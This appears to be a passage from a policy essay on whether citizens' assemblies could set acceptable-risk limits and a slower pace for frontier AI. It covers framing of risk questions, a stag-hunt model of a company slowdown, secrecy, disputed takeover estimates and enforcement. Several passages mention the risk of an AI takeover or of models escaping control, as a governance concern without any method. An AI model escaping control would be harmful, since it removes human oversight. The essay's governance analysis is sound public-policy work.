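If the public were asked for a number, the answer would probably depend on how the question was put. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked college graduates how likely human extinction was by 2100, and the median answer was about 5%. When the researchers gave examples of rare events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in so many", the median was about 1 in 15 million. The respondents evidently had no settled probability in mind. These were estimates of a risk, but answers about acceptable risk would probably be at least as unstable, since few people have ever thought about how much they would accept.

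Public judgements also depend on the time span over which a risk is stated. In a 1978 experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, some people read the chance of dying or being injured on a single car trip, while others read the equivalent chance over a lifetime of driving. Support for compulsory seat belts or airbags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year amounts to about 1 in 200 over fifty years, and organisers who showed only one of these figures would steer the answer.

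A mini-public could reduce these effects by asking each question both ways and showing members where their answers conflict. It could also compare the proposed limit with known risks, as the HSE did, although the choice of comparisons is also a kind of framing. To test its influence, the organisers could give two randomly chosen halves of the group different comparisons and check whether they set similar limits. If the limits differed by a factor of a thousand, the organisers would not yet have a public judgement to report.

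### An assembly to set the pace

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for citizens' assemblies on AI. In September 2026 Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a global assembly on a narrower question, how fast frontier AI should advance. It would be independent of AI companies and national governments. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developers to slow down until safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and both promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the American government to support an international slowdown.

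Landemore and Tang think that the companies cannot slow down by agreement alone, because each fears that the others will race ahead, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same about each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who does not trust the others to stay will chase a hare.

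Suppose each of two companies gets a payoff of 4 if both slow down, 3 if it races, whatever its rival does, and 0 if it slows down alone. A company should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a three-quarters chance that its rival will too. Nobody has to force it, but it needs a good reason to trust the rival. Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need a way to verify each other's conduct and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators can do the checking, but while companies hire them and define the thresholds they check against, their reports will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The assembly is meant to provide the missing independence.

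The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing ahead of a rival who has slowed down were worth 5, more than the shared slowdown, each company would do best to race whatever it expected the other to do. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a company sure its rival would slow down would still do better by racing. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader, is worth less than a shared slowdown. That is true for a company that thinks ruin is likely, but one that thinks the risk is tiny would assign different payoffs, so the disagreement about probability also leads to disagreement about the payoffs.

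Tang (2026) emphasizes rules in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, arguing that under voluntary promises alone, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead, and that manufacturers gave up ozone-depleting chemicals only after the Montreal Protocol set a deadline. That treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. A citizens' assembly could help governments agree on a similar treaty for AI, but it could not replace one.

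### Values before, review after

A forum post of August 2026, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, gives assemblies a smaller role. It argues that they are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear for those values, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions kept to those norms. They are badly suited to finding out what went wrong in a technical incident, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge. For choosing a response to an emergency, which lies in between, the post suggests that an assembly set the permitted range of responses in advance and let officials act quickly within it.

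This division fits the parts of a threshold well. The assembly would choose the harm, the acceptable level and the rule for disagreement, and a later assembly would check whether anyone had departed from them. The division also fits what lay bodies have done so far. The South Australian jury was persuasive on consent and trust, but it needed outside economists to find the weak points of the forecast. But people cannot always settle their values before they learn the facts. Those who have never heard how an AI model could escape control may not know that they have a view on it, so members need a good deal of technical explanation even to make the value judgments.

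### Speed

Citizens' assemblies take nearly a year on average. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warned in November of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. If he is right, an assembly that began today could finish too late to help prevent one.

Landemore replies that the process could start with something quicker. In the first of three stages, chatbots that already reach hundreds of millions of people would ask them what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. In the last stage, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could confirm or replace the draft. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* adds that panels drawn by lot can reconvene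 quickly once they exist. The South Korean participants took only 33 days to study two reactors, in a process that lasted less than four months.

Speed matters less when setting a limit than when responding to an emergency, because a limit can be set in advance. But a limit set in advance covers only dangers that someone has foreseen, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown dangers.

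### Secrecy

Companies cannot show an assembly everything, because details of how a model helped design a virus or break into a network could help an attacker, and some test results are commercial secrets. People who judged surveillance technology also had incomplete information and often guessed.

However, to set a limit, the members need to know what kind of harm is possible, not how to cause it. To review a company's conduct, they need to know whether its risk stayed within the limit. Evaluators with access to the models could report both. Similarly, members of the Dutch committee on the intelligence services read secret files and publish their findings. The assembly would still have to trust the evaluators, and it would have more reason to do so if a public body, rather than the companies, chose and paid them.

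### Disputed estimates

Experts disagree more widely about AI than in the worked example, where their estimates differed a hundredfold. Tang reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within a decade, or roughly 1% a year. That is about a hundred times the highest risk that the HSE would tolerate for any member of the public. Other specialists think the chance is close to zero. Ordinary risk management offers little help, because Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI and note that emerging safety practices often clash with established methods. Reactor experts, by contrast, could check their predictions against thousands of years of combined reactor operation.

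One reply is to break the estimate into pieces. Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability for each link. For AI-assisted phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords, the pieces might include how many attackers use AI, how convincing its messages are and how often filters stop them. Researchers can measure some of these and update the estimate when new data arrive. An assembly would see where the experts disagree, and some of the disagreement might concern one or two links. The method works much better for phishing, which happens every day, than for an AI takeover, which has never happened.

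For harms of that second kind, the members would have to decide without a reliable estimate of the risk. They could, for example, require a company to show that the risk is below the limit before it goes further, so that doubt counts against release. For some models, nobody could meet this requirement. A cautious assembly might accept that result. Others would consider the medicines and discoveries that the rule would delay, and they would be right to do so.

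### Who sets the agenda

An assembly can do harm if it meets too early or discusses the wrong things. A forum post about a proposed global assembly, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, compares it to holding a climate assembly in the early 1970s, which might have called air pollution important and climate change a long-term problem. Politicians could then have cited that verdict for decades. The post also says AI safety would probably not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries. The Swiss assembly of 2025 supports this worry, because its members made no proposal on uncontrollable AI although most people surveyed were concerned about it.

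Organisers can put the threshold on the agenda themselves, but a company or campaign group that did so would invite suspicion. Having both camps write part of the materials, as in South Korea, would reduce this problem. Setting a date for a new assembly to review the threshold would also help, and would stop an early verdict from becoming permanent.

Landemore's quick first stage is weak here, because the companies would use their own models to ask the questions and summarise the answers. Landemore admits this, and cites an Economist investigation that found the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. Using several competing models would leave a record of their disagreements, and people could correct the draft later. But a company should not run a consultation about its own limits, however good its software. A public body could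 use the same technique instead.

### Enforcement

Even a good decision may not be binding. Swedish politicians reinterpreted an advisory vote, and a new Japanese government discarded the results of a national debate. A global assembly would have a harder time because no world government exists to carry out its decisions. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a new UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but their job is to assess evidence and build agreement. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have backed a slower pace without helping to work out the details.

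Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. This kind of influence may work in the long run, but the Declaration gained it slowly, and there may not be much time. Countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research or to chips.

National governments could act sooner. In 2024, Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to discuss fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. According to Tang, 85% of them agreed on a package of proposals, parliament legislated with support from several parties, and advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year. The 94% figure comes from Tang, the minister who ran the process, and the law presumably caused most of the fall. But the case shows how a mini-public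 can get results when a government wants to act and nobody defends the harm. Limits on frontier AI would cost powerful companies far more than rules on fraudulent advertisements.

California could make an assembly's limit binding by requiring companies to include it in their safety frameworks, so that breaking it would be a violation. The maximum fine of $1 million would hardly deter a company like Anthropic, which Kornbluh says went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. To deter such companies, the legislature would have to raise the fine or give a regulator the power to stop a release.

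The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the emphasis on random selection and deliberation, and favours studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly's members go home when it ends, and nobody has organised voters to defend its conclusions. Parties, unions and campaign groups can keep up the pressure for years, as the anti-nuclear movement did in Austria and the opponents of GM crops did in Switzerland. If an assembly proposed a limit on AI, the limit would probably need such allies to hold once a company wanted to exceed it.
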